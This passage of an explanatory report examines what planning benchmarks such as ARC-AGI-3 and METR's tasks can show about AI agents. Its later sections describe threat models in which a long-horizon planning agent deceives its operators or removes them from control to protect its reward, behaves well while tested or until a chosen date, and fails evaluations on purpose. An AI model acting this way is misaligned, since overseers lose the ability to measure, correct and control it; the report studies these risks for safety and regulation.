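The figure means that a success rate for assisted work doesn't measure how well an agent would do alone. But it doesn't show that the agents would have failed without help, because a researcher may step in to rescue a failing task or just to ask for something slightly different. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify the sessions, and describes its methods as preliminary.

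OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This may be because planning takes fewer words than coding. But the company says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so its agents may seldom get the chance to plan at that level. If so, their success on delegated tasks is weak evidence of how they would plan a whole research programme.

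### What long projects involve that the tests leave out

| Feature of a long project | PDDL competition problems | ARC-AGI-3 | METR's software tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results arrive late | No results while planning | A new picture after every action | The agent can usually run its code at once |
| Goals change | No | No | No |
| Other people or agents react | No | Only characters that follow fixed rules | No |
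| Choices are irreversible | In some domains | Levels can restart, and some games allow undo | Mistakes seldom have serious consequences |
| Time a person needs | Not measured | Median attempt of 7.4 minutes | Mostly under eight hours |

Other tests have some of these missing features. Vending-Bench has suppliers to bargain with and deliveries to wait for, and a player who dies in NetHack can't continue that game. None of the tests described so far combines all five features.

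The missing features also make foresight hard to replace with trial and error. In a game that shows the result of every action, a player can learn from hundreds of results in a few minutes. A manager whose decisions take a month to show results can learn from only six rounds of them in half a year, and one who starts by signing a five-year lease may not get a second attempt. An agent that relies on trial and error could therefore earn high scores on short tests and do badly on a project where results are slow and decisions are hard to reverse.

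Another difficulty is that goals and other people's behavior can change. The best plan in March may be useless in June because a competitor has cut its prices or the client wants something else. A good planner would keep options open, for instance by renting equipment it might not need for long. On a test with a fixed goal and fixed rules, this caution would only make the plan less efficient.

ARC Prize accepts that its games are limited in this way, and said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove a system had general intelligence.

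### Planning agents that may be unsafe to test

A further problem for safety decisions is that a system that plans well may have reasons to behave differently during a test. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article co-written by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, explains the concern with a system trained to maximise a reward. Its operators might be able to withhold the reward, for example when they dislike what it does. A system that looks only a few steps ahead may never consider that possibility. One that plans far ahead could work out that it would get more reward in the long run if nobody could withhold it. It would then have an incentive to deceive its operators or remove them from control, if it had the opportunity.

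Cohen and colleagues argue that the same incentive applies to "long-term planning agents" in general. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes these as advanced systems capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. Cohen and colleagues worry most about systems that plan over a long horizon far better than people do. This description sets no minimum number of steps or hours, and even a perfect score on ten-minute games would not show that a system meets it.

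It is hard to test whether an AI system would escape human control. A test can't show what the system would do with a real opportunity to escape unless it provides one, and providing one could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The system may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, adds that the system could behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use.

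Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Osogami quotes their rule, which counts a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources in training to make the dangerous abilities possible. A regulator could apply such a rule without running a planning test.

Osogami objects that a limit on training resources would miss systems that gain much of their ability by reasoning at length when people use them. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human approval. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators would allow 100. But this approach relies on past good behaviour, so it is vulnerable to the agent he describes, which waits for the right moment.

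Concern about long-term planning also depends on what a system is trying to achieve, which planning scores don't measure. A system could solve puzzles efficiently and have no goal that lasts beyond the session. A high score is evidence that a system could carry out a harmful plan of similar difficulty, but not that it would try to.

### What a success or a failure can support

If a system actually completes a task without having seen the solution, and without using a tool or simple rule in place of its own planning, it has at least the ability the task required. A failure doesn't set an upper limit on ability, because the system may have lacked time, memory or a suitable harness. Treating Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 as its limit would have seriously underestimated what it could do with its earlier reasoning available.

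Chance makes failures less informative as well. A system that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 5% of cases, so ten straight failures don't rule out a success rate of about one in four. Even rare success can matter when attempts are easy to repeat. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

A system's failure is more informative when researchers have tried hard to help it succeed. Kirgis and colleagues increased the model's reasoning, revised the harness, extended the deadline and tried a second model. The failures that remained are better evidence of a real weakness than a single low score would be, but another harness or a newer model might still do better.

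How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. A company choosing an agent for a month-long project needs to know how often it succeeds on similar projects, and one impressive success is weak evidence of that. Someone deciding whether a system needs tighter security can reasonably act on a single clean success, or even on signs of one. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. That evidence concerned hacking, but the same reasoning applies to planning.

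A low planning score is much weaker grounds for relaxing safeguards, especially if the system can tell that it is being tested, because it can then fail on purpose. High scores are harder to fake, since a model can't produce a valid plan for a new and difficult problem without the ability to find one. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding an evaluation from capable models is becoming infeasible. Anyone relying on a low score would need separate evidence that the model had tried.
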